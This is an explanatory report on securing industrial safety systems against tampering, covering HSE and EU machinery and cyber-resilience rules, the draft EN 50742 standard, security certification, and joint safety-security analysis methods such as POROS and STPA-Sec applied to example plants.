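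IEC 61511 notes that the duty "can be" the owner's, which is reasonable because only the owner knows who enters the control room or what else is on the network. But this makes it easy for a maker to leave security to the owner, while the owner assumes that a certified controller is secure. Contracts can prevent this by stating who does the assessment, who pays for patches and how long the maker will provide them. The last point is especially important for equipment that may run for decades.

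An operator also can't repair a flaw in the maker's firmware, as Triton showed. The maker should therefore still have to fix the product, even when the operator is responsible for assessing the risk.

### The British regulator's answer

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects sites where a major accident could happen, and the law requires operators to control that risk whatever its cause. According to HSE, its inspectors had no technical and regulatory framework for cybersecurity, so the agency wrote one and published it in March 2017 as guidance known as OG86. The guidance is primarily for inspectors, but operators can read it to find out what HSE expects.

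OG86 is only guidance, but it carries more weight than an IEC Technical Report because HSE uses it as a benchmark for compliance with the law. An operator who falls well short of it may face enforcement, which gives companies that aim only for approval a reason to deal with security.

To test the guidance, HSE inspected volunteer operators, including chemical manufacturers, a refinery and a gas terminal, between November 2017 and May 2018. The ratings in HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* are based on eight operators. None had met all the objectives, which HSE expected because the guidance was so new. They had made more progress on technical protection than on procedures, staff skills, suppliers and the detection of attacks. Many had asked the team in charge of control equipment to manage cyber risk as well, but only a few had given that team more resources.

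HSE found some new systems running Windows 7, which would lose its normal support within two years, so they were already nearly obsolete from a security standpoint. The agency expected the whole sector to take "many years" to manage the risk properly.

The results show that even companies interested in the subject had plenty left to do a year after the guidance appeared. However, eight operators cannot represent the whole industry, and volunteers probably did better than average, as HSE points out. Some volunteered because they thought they were ahead of the others. The results are also too old to show how well British plants are protected in 2026.

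HSE has since changed its benchmark from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443. Two of its specialist inspectors, Evans and Buttrick, presented the change at a conference in October 2025 (*Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*, 2025). Capula, which advises operators on such work, reports in *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) that the change took effect on 1 April 2026 for the highest tier of major-hazard sites that need enhanced security. It explains that OG86 was an internal guide to basic protection and lacked the depth sites need to detect, withstand and recover from serious attacks.

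The change avoids the cost of maintaining a national guide alongside an international standard. It also makes parts of IEC 62443 matter in practice to operators who could previously treat them as optional. But HSE's major-hazard inspections do not cover an ordinary factory with a robot and a press, and its authority over a British chemical plant gives it little direct control over a foreign manufacturer of the plant's controllers.

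### Adding a security certificate

Buyers can ask for a security certificate alongside the safety certificate. The ISASecure scheme, run by a subsidiary of the International Society of Automation (ISA), certifies both products and development processes. For a product certificate, ISASecure examines the component's security features and the supplier's development practices against two parts of IEC 62443. The process certificate covers the supplier's work from first concept to maintenance, including how it handles vulnerabilities over the long term.

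A product security certificate covers things that a safety certificate leaves out, such as whether the controller checks who is sending it a new program. A certificate for the maker's processes may be more useful to an owner who expects to keep a controller for 20 years, because it gives some evidence that the maker can deal with flaws nobody has found yet.

ISASecure's *CSA Certified Components* list includes ABB safety controllers certified in 2020 and 2025, but both only at Level 1, the lowest level. The newer Tricon is also certified at Level 1. A higher level would be more relevant to a deliberate attack on the reactor's trip.

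In August 2026, ISA (2026) announced that ISASecure was working with the US National Security Agency (NSA) on a stricter certificate for high-criticality components. It will build on the existing product certificate, and the NSA has published six additional technical requirements for high-criticality controllers. Once the scheme is complete and the NSA has accepted it, the agency will use it to help decide which components to approve for US national security systems.

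The scheme was still in development at the time of the announcement, and its purpose is government procurement, not the safety of chemical plants. Manufacturers might sell the same controllers to other customers, who would also benefit. But no plant owner can rely on the certificate yet, and even a government buyer would have to install the controller properly.

A second certificate, for security, also does not prove that the safety and security features work together. A security assessor could correctly approve the account lockout described earlier, and a safety assessor could correctly approve the trip, without either checking that a locked-out operator can still stop the reactor.

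Having two certificates can slow patching, because each applies to a particular version, and a new version that fixes a flaw may need approval from both assessors. The buyer should check that both certificates cover the same version and ask how quickly each assessor handles security fixes.

Neither product certificate covers the key left in "program", the shared password or the remote connection added after installation. ISASecure has introduced a separate scheme for plant owners that comes closer to addressing these problems because it covers the site where the equipment is used. Someone assessing the reactor's site could find out whether the workstation is locked away and whether anyone has installed the patch, which someone assessing only the controller could not.

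## What European law requires of machinery from 2027

Buyers can choose whether to ask for a security certificate, but from 20 January 2027 anyone who puts a new machine on the European market must by law protect its safety against tampering. This duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive.

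The regulation covers machinery, roughly any assembly of linked parts with a drive and at least one moving part. It also covers safety components sold separately, including software. The robots, presses and cranes in the earlier examples qualify. A chemical reactor as a whole probably does not, although its stirrer and pumps may. Process plants could still benefit indirectly, because makers such as Pilz sell the same safety controllers for them as for machines.

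### What a machine must withstand

Annex III of the regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, which every machine must meet where they are relevant. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", is new:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The maker must identify the software and data that the machine's compliance depends on, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
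- Hardware that carries signals for reaching critical software needs the same protection.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, its configuration and the relevant hardware, whether legitimate or not.

Section 1.2.1 covers control systems. The 2006 directive already required these to prevent hazardous situations and withstand external influences, and the Swedish research institute RISE points out in *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity* that this basic requirement remains. The new text adds intentional influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Makers can no longer take "external influences" to mean only heat, vibration and electrical noise, as they could under the directive.

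The regulation requires the control system to withstand a foreseeable attack, whereas IEC 61508 only recommends a threat analysis after engineers have identified such an attack.

The regulation does not specify how strong an attack machinery must withstand. The duty applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and protection against corruption has to be "adequate". If the state of the art does not allow a maker to reach every objective, Annex III requires the maker to come as close as possible. A robot maker could reasonably argue that a team like the one behind Triton is not a foreseeable attacker of a bakery's packing line. After the attacks on freezers and wind farms, it would be much harder to call a login with a default password unforeseeable.

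It is also unclear whether "third parties" includes a factory's own technician. Section 1.1.9 is not limited to third parties, so it should cover a technician who secretly alters the safety program. It is less certain that either section covers a technician who misuses the ordinary controls without changing anything.

Under these requirements, the maker of a crane remote like those in the earlier experiments would have to prevent an imitated transmitter from creating a hazardous situation. ABB could no longer defend its weak password protection as a design choice, at least if the passwords guarded settings that could injure someone.

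### Records of interference

Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of every version of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold. The log must cover five years from each upload. Its only stated purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

Neither section requires the machine to warn anyone about a change or the owner to read the log, so the log is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. Such records would make the weekly comparison of the reactor's program with an approved copy easier, but somebody would still have to do it.

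A machine's evidence about itself is only as reliable as the part that produces it. A controller infected with malware like Triton might keep reporting its old version number. Evidence that a separate device collects and stores would be harder to falsify.

### Who checks the machine

The regulation has two lists of products that need special procedures. For all other products, the maker alone assesses the machine, signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking.

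| Product | List | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cell; crane that lifts only loads | Neither | The maker alone |
| Hand-fed metal press; light curtain; safety controller | Annex I, Part B | The maker alone if it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body is involved |
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | Annex I, Part A | A notified body is always involved |

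The notified body can examine a specimen of the product, check each unit, or approve and monitor the maker's quality system.

These lists do not reflect the risk of attack well. Part B includes metal presses above a certain speed and travel if a person loads or unloads them. If a robot does both jobs, the press is no longer in that category, even though it is now connected to another computer. The European Commission must base changes to the lists on the likelihood and severity of harm, using accident data among other things. Since very few known accidents come from attacks, such data are unlikely to lead the Commission to add networked robot cells soon.

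Self-assessment can be sound, since the maker usually knows the machine best. The maker must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can demand source code if they need it to check compliance. These powers only help if authorities use them, and in the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission describes Europe's market surveillance authorities as under-resourced and their enforcement capacity as insufficient. The regulation formally closes the gap for unlisted machines, but whether it does so in practice depends largely on the maker.

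According to the minutes, a notified body must assess a Part B product if harmonised standards do not cover the security requirements or the maker does not fully apply those standards. Type-examination certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. A maker who needs a notified body for the new requirements can obtain a supplementary certificate for security alone, without repeating the whole examination.

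Under the regulation, machinery certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to conform to sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 as far as the certificate covers them, provided that the Official Journal cites the scheme. A private certificate such as ISASecure's does not have this legal effect, though it may still help a maker document the design.

### From a list of safety functions to a security level

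Designers and testers need a more precise definition of "adequate" protection, so CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical equipment, is developing EN 50742. The draft, *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption* (2025), addresses section 1.1.9 and the parts of section 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and logs. Companies can follow either Approach A, which is specific to machinery, or Approach B, which relies on IEC 62443.

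Approach A can be followed with the robot that feeds a press, linked so that the emergency stop on the press stops both machines.

To **identify what needs protection**, the designer starts with the ordinary risk assessment, which should already list the hazards and the safety functions that reduce them. One hazard is the robot arm striking a worker, and one of the safety functions is the linked stop. The designer then lists the software, data and connections that could affect that function. The draft counts any link that can exchange information as a connection, including a single wire, a card reader or the power supply wires. For the linked stop, the list would include the press controller's program, the network between the machines and any maintenance port.

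The designer must also define the security context, meaning the protection the machine's surroundings provide. A locked cabinet and a separate network make some attacks much harder. A maker who assumes such protection has less to do, as under ISO 10218.

Pilz's training outline *prEN 50742* lists exposure, the attacker's capability and the window of opportunity as factors that together determine the attack potential. A remote connection that stays open all year gives anyone who can reach it a much longer window than a maintenance port inside a locked cabinet gives someone already in the building.

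The rating deliberately leaves out the probability that someone will use a vulnerability maliciously, which, according to the draft, nobody can predict. German test bodies have made this an explicit rule in DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), a checklist of 66 questions based on the draft. DGUV is the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Under this rule, the maker must consider how likely an attempt is to succeed, but may not count the probability of becoming a target. The bakery's supplier therefore cannot lower the rating by arguing that nobody would attack a bakery.

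As in the railway method that Braband recommended, the designer rates how hard an attack would be, not how often one will come.

Each safety function then receives a safety-related security level (SRSL), based on the attack potential and the severity of the harm the function prevents. The levels range from SRSL 0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL 3, for a significant or critical attack potential, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a summary by the consultancy IBF Solutions. For functions with several vulnerabilities, DGUV's checklist includes a check on whether the manufacturer used the highest rating. One open remote connection can therefore raise the level of a stop function linked to it, even if every other port is locked.

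SRSLs, SILs and the security levels in IEC 62443 are separate scales, although all three use small numbers. A light curtain could have a high SIL and a low SRSL because it prevents severe injuries but has no outside connection.

Under the draft, the designer first eliminates vulnerabilities that can lead to hazardous situations, for example by removing an unneeded interface. If that is impossible, the designer reduces them, for example by requiring users to authenticate themselves. The instructions must tell the user how to compensate for any that remain. Pilz groups the protection requirements under authorisation, authentication, software integrity, authenticity and physical tampering.

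Hard-wiring the linked stop's button to both machines would count as elimination. If the maker keeps the network link, the robot should at least be able to check who sent a message. A manual instruction to "connect only to a trusted network" is the weakest choice, because it leaves the vulnerability in place and relies on the factory to secure the network.

DGUV's checklist also requires the maker to check and document that the security measures do not make the machine less safe. Such conflicts can go unnoticed when safety and security are certified separately.

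EN 50742 also has worked examples, including a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. The crane suits the method well because an attacker within radio range needs no access to the factory or its network.

### Weaknesses of the method

The draft states that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". This is true if the risk assessment has already found every hazard, since an intruder can make the arm strike someone only if the arm is able to. But Hänninen and colleagues reported new hazards in their mine study. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new hazard. In practice, a designer may treat the original list of hazards as complete and never consider a combination of movements that only a deliberate attacker would produce.

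The definition of an intervention also has a gap, because it covers changes to safety programs, calibration data and firmware but not normal operational changes such as the opening of a safety gate. If an intruder sends a false signal that a gate is closed, the controller may treat it as a normal change and not log it, so the authenticity measures would have to stop the attack.

The logging rules are otherwise fairly demanding. *Security-Anforderungen der Maschinenverordnung* (Traxler, 2026), a presentation from Pilz's Austrian subsidiary, lists them. The machine must keep at least the latest intervention of each type, store the records for at least five years and protect them from manipulation. Nobody may delete the records except through an authorised procedure, and the deletion must be logged. DGUV's testers try to make a change, read the records and tamper with them. Their checklist also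 covers software that displays safety instructions, which is relevant because Quarta and colleagues made a robot's display falsely show that the motors were off.

DGUV does not award a separate mark to machines that pass this test, because the test covers only the regulation's minimum requirements for protection against corruption.

### The IEC 62443 route

Approach B suits companies that already work with the IEC 62443 series. They apply part 4-1 to their development process, part 3-3 to the machine as a system and part 4-2 to its components. The draft adds requirements for identifying software and for persistency.

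A large controller maker with an established security process would probably choose Approach B and reuse much of its existing evidence. A small firm that builds wood saws might find Approach A easier, since it starts from a risk assessment the firm has to do anyway. Approach A also keeps the designer's attention on each safety function, whereas a company using Approach B could meet many general security requirements and still spend too little time on the signal that stops the blade. But Approach B's development process should be better at handling flaws that nobody has found yet.

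The two routes have the same legal effect if the standard is cited. It is too early to say whether they give the same protection, because nobody has published a comparison of machines built by each route.

### A standard that may arrive late

On 5 October 2026, about 15 weeks before the regulation applies, EN 50742 was still in its final vote, according to IBF Solutions. In April, the expert group had been told to expect publication in October, with efforts under way to have the standard cited in the Official Journal before January. Under CENELEC's *Finalization and implementation of European Standards*, a text counts as ratified exactly five weeks after CENELEC circulates a positive vote result. By early December, there was no public sign of a result or a citation.

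Until EN 50742 is cited in the Official Journal, following it gives no presumption of conformity. The maker of a robot cell can still use the draft as guidance and sign the declaration, but the maker of a safety controller cannot rely on it to avoid a notified body. Notified bodies can work without the finished standard, as TÜV SÜD did in April when it certified Pilz's PNOZmulti 2 under the new regulation.

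Other machinery standards alone will not cover the gap. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from the construction equipment industry, explains that the Commission intends to cite existing standards with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as cybersecurity. A press maker could therefore follow a cited press standard in full and still lack a presumption of conformity with the security requirements.

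The Commission is also preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation, which KAN (2025), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, expected by January 2027. One of its working groups was to deal with protection against corruption.

### Machines already in use

The regulation applies when a machine first goes on the market or into service. It does not require the owner of a 2015 press to protect the machine's software, and dealers may keep selling machines lawfully placed on the market before 20 January 2027. EN 50742 also excludes machinery installed before its publication.

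The regulation exempts a safety component that replaces an identical one if the original machine's manufacturer supplies it. This is sensible for keeping old machines running, but it also lets security weaknesses persist after 2027. An owner who replaces a broken safety controller in 2032 may lawfully receive the same model with the same weak passwords.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, except for private individuals who alter their own. A physical or digital modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either extra measures for stability or mechanical strength, or new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system.

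That last condition was plainly written for physical changes. Suppose a factory connects its robot cell to the internet for remote maintenance, which is the kind of change that most often creates a security dependency after installation. The risk of an attack rises, perhaps considerably, but the remedy is likely to be a firewall or a better password, which leaves the safety control system and the fences unchanged. The change would then probably not count as substantial, and nobody would have to assess the machine again.

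The user's other choices are also largely outside these rules. EN 50742 does not address the user's role, although its last resort is instructions to the user. Member states can set their own requirements for protecting workers who use machines. As voluntary help, DGUV (2024) offers a checklist for operators and a section on analysing existing machines. An owner who ignores the maker's instruction to use an isolated network does not make the maker's declaration false.

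### Vulnerabilities found after the sale

A machine can meet the Machinery Regulation on the day of sale and become easy to attack three years later. Its maker must correct it if there is reason to believe it does not conform, and authorities can order action even against a compliant machine if it presents a risk. But the regulation does not explicitly require makers to supply security updates.

The Cyber Resilience Act supplies much of what is missing. This EU law covers products with digital elements that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, so it applies to many machines and controllers. It came into force in December 2024, and its duties begin in two stages:

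- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents.
- From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the Act's full requirements, which include secure design, handling vulnerabilities and providing security updates.

The reporting duty covers equipment that the Machinery Regulation does not. HBC-radiomatic, which makes radio remote controls for machines, explains in *Cyber security in industrial radio remote control systems* (2025) that the duty applies to all products in the field, regardless of when they went on the market. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in a crane remote from 2012, its manufacturer would have to report it, but the reporting duty would not require the manufacturer to provide an update.

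The Act gives owners of new products a much better chance of receiving a fix, but it does not require them to install it. A certified controller still needs to be reassessed after a change.

The Act also protects things unrelated to injury, such as confidential data, while the Machinery Regulation addresses corruption that makes the machine dangerous. A maker has to satisfy both, and doing well under one does not prove compliance with the other. The Act's supporting standards are also running close to the deadline. CYS, the standards body of Cyprus, listed the first two parts of a series on products with digital elements as in formal vote, with a date of 9 October 2026.

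### The request for a delay

Manufacturers object mainly to the timing. In January 2026, a year before the regulation applies, the machine tool association CECIMO published the *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). The signatories asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and the logging rule in section 1.2.1 until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. They argued that the requirements were unclear, that standards would arrive too late, and that having two deadlines would force companies to go through redesign and assessment twice, with small firms suffering most.

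The Commission told its expert group in April that it did not expect to support a delay and was prioritizing the standards instead. One manufacturers' representative suggested having a "Plan B". The amendment the EU adopted in July changed the rules on AI but not the security deadline.

The manufacturers were right about the standard. A company that spends two years designing a machine cannot wait for a text that is still being voted on 15 weeks before the deadline, and it cannot tell from the legal wording alone how much protection is adequate. Complying in two rounds is also a real problem, though companies can reduce it by designing for both laws at once. Traxler advises product makers to start applying the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements now.

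But the legal text has been public since June 2023, and machines sold during the eleven-month delay could run for twenty years with weaker protection. No later rule would require their owners to upgrade them. A temporary tolerance for makers who had followed the draft in good faith would have dealt with the uncertainty with less harm to safety. However, the signatories did not ask to delay the duty to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, which would still have applied from January 2027.

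### AI safety components

Some safety functions, such as a camera system that stops a robot when it recognises a person nearby, rely on machine learning. Until the summer of 2026, makers of such systems expected to have to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, changed this. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the relevant articles.

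The new regulation exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act's requirements. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on cybersecurity, which cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

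This leaves a period of up to about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies but its specific AI requirements may not. During that time, Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 still apply to AI safety components as to any other software, so the maker must protect a trained model on the machine against alteration. Systems with self-evolving behaviour must not change their own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while learning. A notified body must also examine safety components with such behaviour, since they are in Part A.

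The rules are less clear about a model that learned from examples during development and never changes afterwards. Its maker could argue that the model's behaviour is not "self-evolving". A camera that detects people would still be in Part B as a protective device, so its maker could avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The regulation is less clear about attacks that leave the machine's software untouched. Someone might wear or place a printed pattern that makes the camera overlook a person. No device has been connected, the program is the approved version, and the log of interventions is empty. The duty to withstand malicious external influences should cover this in principle, but it does not specify which patterns to test or how many failures are acceptable. Section 1.1.9 protects data that are critical to the machine's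 compliance, but it is uncertain whether that includes training images that are poisoned and never leave the developer's computers.

Under the July regulation, a high-risk system that follows the harmonised standards for the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of Annex III until machinery has its own AI standards. This presumption helps only where such standards exist and cover the attack in question, and makers do not have to use them.

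Machines whose software-based safety systems have self-evolving behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. If a robot struck someone, those records might show that the camera system had classified the area as empty, but not whether this was an ordinary error or someone had deliberately caused it.

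## Analysing safety and security together

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that a machine's safety depends on, but it prescribes no method for finding them. This is harder in a process plant, because an intruder could combine changes to several valves and alarms that would each do little damage alone. Several methods now analyse safety and security together to find such combinations before an accident. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from their developers, but even a short analysis can change a design.

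### Working backwards from an accident

Many plant operators already carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or other quantity deviated from its intended value. The team may dismiss a combination of deviations because it would rarely occur by chance.

The Bologna researchers who compiled the incident database reverse this procedure, starting from an unwanted event and asking which commands could cause it. *A Systematic Methodology for the Identification of Major Accidents* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2020) presented PHAROS, which deals with major accidents such as the release of a hazardous substance. *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2021) added POROS, which also covers damaged equipment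 and lost production.

Both methods assume that the intruder already controls the process control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS). The analysts therefore don't have to work out how the intruder got in, and general IT skills are enough. They also need the plant's drawings, its control and safety logic, and engineers who understand the process.

Working backwards also keeps the task manageable. The platform in the POROS case study has 15 components that the control systems can operate, counting the turbine and its compressors as one. Even if each could only be normal or manipulated, there would be 32,768 patterns to consider. The researchers started from the most serious events and arrived at 12 combinations.

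### A gas compression platform

The offshore platform compresses natural gas. A separator removes liquid from the incoming gas, and two compressors driven by a gas turbine then raise the pressure in two stages. Seawater coolers cool the gas, and smaller drums catch any remaining liquid, which could damage the compressors.

POROS has nine steps, which amount to the following work:

- Collect the documents and divide the plant into sections, in this case two.
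- List the components that the control systems operate, and what an intruder could make each one do.
- List the unwanted events and score each from 1 to 4 for harm to finances, reputation, the environment and people.
- For the serious events, identify the physical mechanism, such as excess pressure, and the combinations of manipulations that would produce it.
- List the safeguards that would oppose each combination, and separate those that work through the control systems from those that do not.

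A six-hour shutdown would cost about $355,000 and scored 2 for finances. Damage to a compressor scored 4 because it would stop production for about four weeks. At the same rate, that would cost almost $40 million. The researchers kept only events with at least one score of 3 or more. No event scored above 1 for harm to people, because the platform is normally unmanned. The case is therefore about expensive damage. The same gas release on a crewed platform would need a different score.

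Seven of the 12 combinations involve a single component. For example, closing one valve on the gas outlet could raise the pressure too far. But the intruder would usually also have to keep the SIS from responding, so Iaiani and colleagues consider the SIS the most critical part of the control network.

Relief valves counter only three of the 12 combinations. They do nothing about an overfilled separator or a turbine that keeps starting and stopping. In the PHAROS example, an onshore oil and gas separator, relief valves likewise protect against excess pressure but not against a wrong liquid level.

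The results also suggest a gap in the platform's protection. The only safeguards listed against an intruder cutting off the cooling water are temperature alarms and a manual shutdown switch. The worksheet may be incomplete, however, because a later analysis of the same platform mentions a shutdown triggered by very high temperature. An owner would want to check whether the plant has one.

Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani (2023) also ranked the attacks in that later analysis, *Identification of cyber-risks for the control and safety instrumented systems*. They multiplied a score for how little plant knowledge an attack requires by a score for how simple it is, up to a maximum of 16. Repeatedly starting and stopping the turbine scored 8, the highest of eight routes to a gas release, because even someone who knew nothing about the process might try it. No relief valve protects against it. Five ways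 of forcing a shutdown with a false signal also scored 8.

The scores are useful for deciding what to look at first. But Braband's objection to multiplying ranks applies to them, so an attack that scores 8 is not twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 4.

### The reactor, worked backwards

The same reasoning gives a short worksheet for the reactor. It assumes that the intruder controls both systems, and it adds an outlet valve, a level alarm and a catch basin to the earlier example.

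| Unwanted event | Manipulations needed | Barriers reachable over a network | Barriers that are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor overheats and bursts | Raise the feed; alter the trip so that it does not act | Temperature trip, alarms, operator's screen controls | Relief valve, mechanical limit on the feed, hard-wired stop button |
| The reactor overfills and liquid escapes | Keep the feed open; close the outlet; suppress the level alarm | Level alarm, operator's screen controls | Catch basin, which only contains the spill |
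| False shutdowns lead staff to bypass the trip | Falsify temperature readings | Voting between sensors | None |

A conventional analysis of an overheating reactor might count the feed controller, the alarm with the operator's response, and the trip as three layers of protection. This intruder could remove all three, so the design depends on the last column.

The designer can strengthen that column by fitting a restriction orifice, a plate with a fixed hole, in the feed pipe. Suppose the reactor normally receives 100 kg of reactant a minute and can remove the heat from 120 kg, but the feed valve passes 300 kg when fully open. With a plate that passes no more than 120 kg, an intruder could no longer overheat the reactor just by raising the feed. The stop button should cut the power to a feed valve that springs shut when it loses power. The relief valve needs to be large enough for the fastest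 possible feed with the trip disabled and the vent closed, rather than for one plausible fault.

The last column lists no barrier that prevents overfilling. An overflow pipe to a safe tank or a float that mechanically closes the feed would provide one. False shutdowns have no physical remedy, so spending on network security and the time limit on bypasses described earlier would do the most good there.

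The worksheet also affects how the network is divided. In *Process hazard and operability analysis of BPCS and SIS malicious manipulations*, Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani (2023) recommend separate security zones for components that an attacker would need to manipulate in combination. For example, a stolen login for the reactor's feed controls should not also give access to the trip. The POROS paper warns, though, that barriers between systems that have to work together can make failures more likely, so adding zones is not always better.

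### STPA-Sec and unsafe control actions

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as a problem of control rather than reliability, as *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) explains. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), Young and Leveson extended it to attacks and called the extension STPA-Sec. They wanted analysts to focus less on individual threats and more on the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state.

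Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Cyber Vulnerabilities in ICS* (2019) sets out four steps. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent, models who or what controls each part of the system, identifies unsafe control actions, and looks for scenarios that could cause them. A command such as "close the feed valve" can be unsafe in several ways:

- The controller does not give it when the temperature passes the limit.
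- The controller gives it when it should not, for instance in a false shutdown.
- The command comes too late.
- The command ends too soon, and the valve reopens while the reactor is still hot.

The team then asks what could cause each one. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) lists prompts for this step, including tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. On the reactor, these correspond to a false temperature reading, an altered trip limit and a flooded network.

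A control action can be unsafe even when no component has failed. STPA-Sec can therefore find a trip whose limit somebody has changed from 150 °C to 250 °C, which an analysis of component failures would miss. STPA-Sec also treats people as controllers, so a shift manager's decision to bypass the trip belongs in the model. PHAROS and POROS could easily overlook that decision because they trace an unwanted event back to manipulated valves and machines.

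STPA-Sec is weaker on information that does not directly control anything. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises it for leaving out matters such as data confidentiality, which are critical to security but not to safety. A control diagram also does not show whether a relief valve is big enough.

### Bow-ties and attack trees

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and barriers on the lines between them. An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives, and others have to succeed together.

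In 2018, Abdo, Kaouk and colleagues combined attack trees and bow-ties in a "cyber bowtie", where an attack tree can supply causes for the left side of the bow-tie. For the reactor, one tree would show how to raise the feed and another how to disable the trip. If the same shared password appears in both trees, the team can see that stealing it would let someone create the danger and remove the protection.

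Iaiani and colleagues object that this approach covers how attackers get into the control systems but does not help analysts find the physical manipulations that would cause harm. They are promoting a rival method, POROS, but they also suggest using its results as input to a cyber bow-tie. That is probably the best use of both, because POROS identifies the harmful manipulations and the bow-tie shows how attackers could get in to carry them out.

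| Method | What it takes in | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHAROS and POROS | Plant drawings, control and safety logic, unwanted events | Sets of manipulations and the safeguards that oppose them | How the intruder gets in; decisions by staff |
| STPA-Sec | Losses to prevent; a model of the control structure | Unsafe control actions and scenarios behind them | Confidential data; the physical capacity of safeguards |
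| Bow-tie with attack trees | Known hazards, barriers and ways into the network | A picture of the path from intrusion to harm | Manipulations and weaknesses that nobody has thought of |

For the US nuclear industry, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) developed HAZCADS, which joins STPA to fault trees, diagrams of how failures combine to cause an event. It sorts these combinations into those with only hardware failures, those with both hardware failures and unsafe commands, and those with only unsafe commands. The last group deserves the most attention, because an attacker would not have to wait for hardware to fail. *Evaluation of Joint Cyber/Safety Risk in Nuclear Power Systems* applies HAZCADS to the emergency core cooling of a generic boiling water reactor, for a small coolant leak and for general disturbances such as an unintended reactor trip.

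### Safety cases that include attacks

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Security-Informed Safety* (2013), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud considered how security might affect an existing safety case.

For the reactor, the main claim might be that the trip closes the feed at 150 °C. This depends on three smaller claims: the sensors read correctly, the controller runs the approved program and the valve closes. Failure rates and test results are evidence that faults are unlikely to make these claims false. In a security-informed case, the analyst also checks whether each claim would hold if someone tried to make it false. The claim about the program would then need new evidence, such as a record of who can change the program and the weekly comparison with an approved copy. The claim about the valve may need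 little more evidence if a spring closes the valve.

Such a case makes assumptions easier to check later. If the argument relies on an isolated safety network, a technician who wants to add a remote connection can see which claims would no longer hold. But a safety case only organises the findings of other analyses; it does not identify new hazards. An assessor can also accept a false claim because the argument for it is well written, so someone independent should look for flaws in the argument.

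### Evidence from trials

Work from 2025 has extended these methods more than it has tested them. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) combines attacks, failures and defences in one diagram. It cites a 2023 survey by Nicoletti and colleagues, who found no model that precisely represents how safety and security interact. Existing models mostly combine parts made for one field or the other. A tree might therefore include both an intruder and an account lockout without showing that the lockout could stop an operator from cutting the feed.

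Software support is also limited. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reviews tools for STPA and STPA-Sec and finds that all of them generate causal scenarios only semi-automatically.

In the most direct comparison, which is older and very small, Torkildson and colleagues analysed a 3-metre self-steering model ship with STPA-Sec alone and then added other ways of looking for threats. They found five more threats with data flow diagrams, two with descriptions of how someone might misuse the system, one with an attack tree, one with a business process diagram and none with a model of social relationships. They identified more safety risks when they analysed security first.

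These results support checking data flows as well as control actions. They are weak evidence for ranking the methods, because the same researchers had already studied the ship and knew more about it with each attempt. Many of the additional threats involved missing encryption, and the study did not show how many of these threats could cause a collision.

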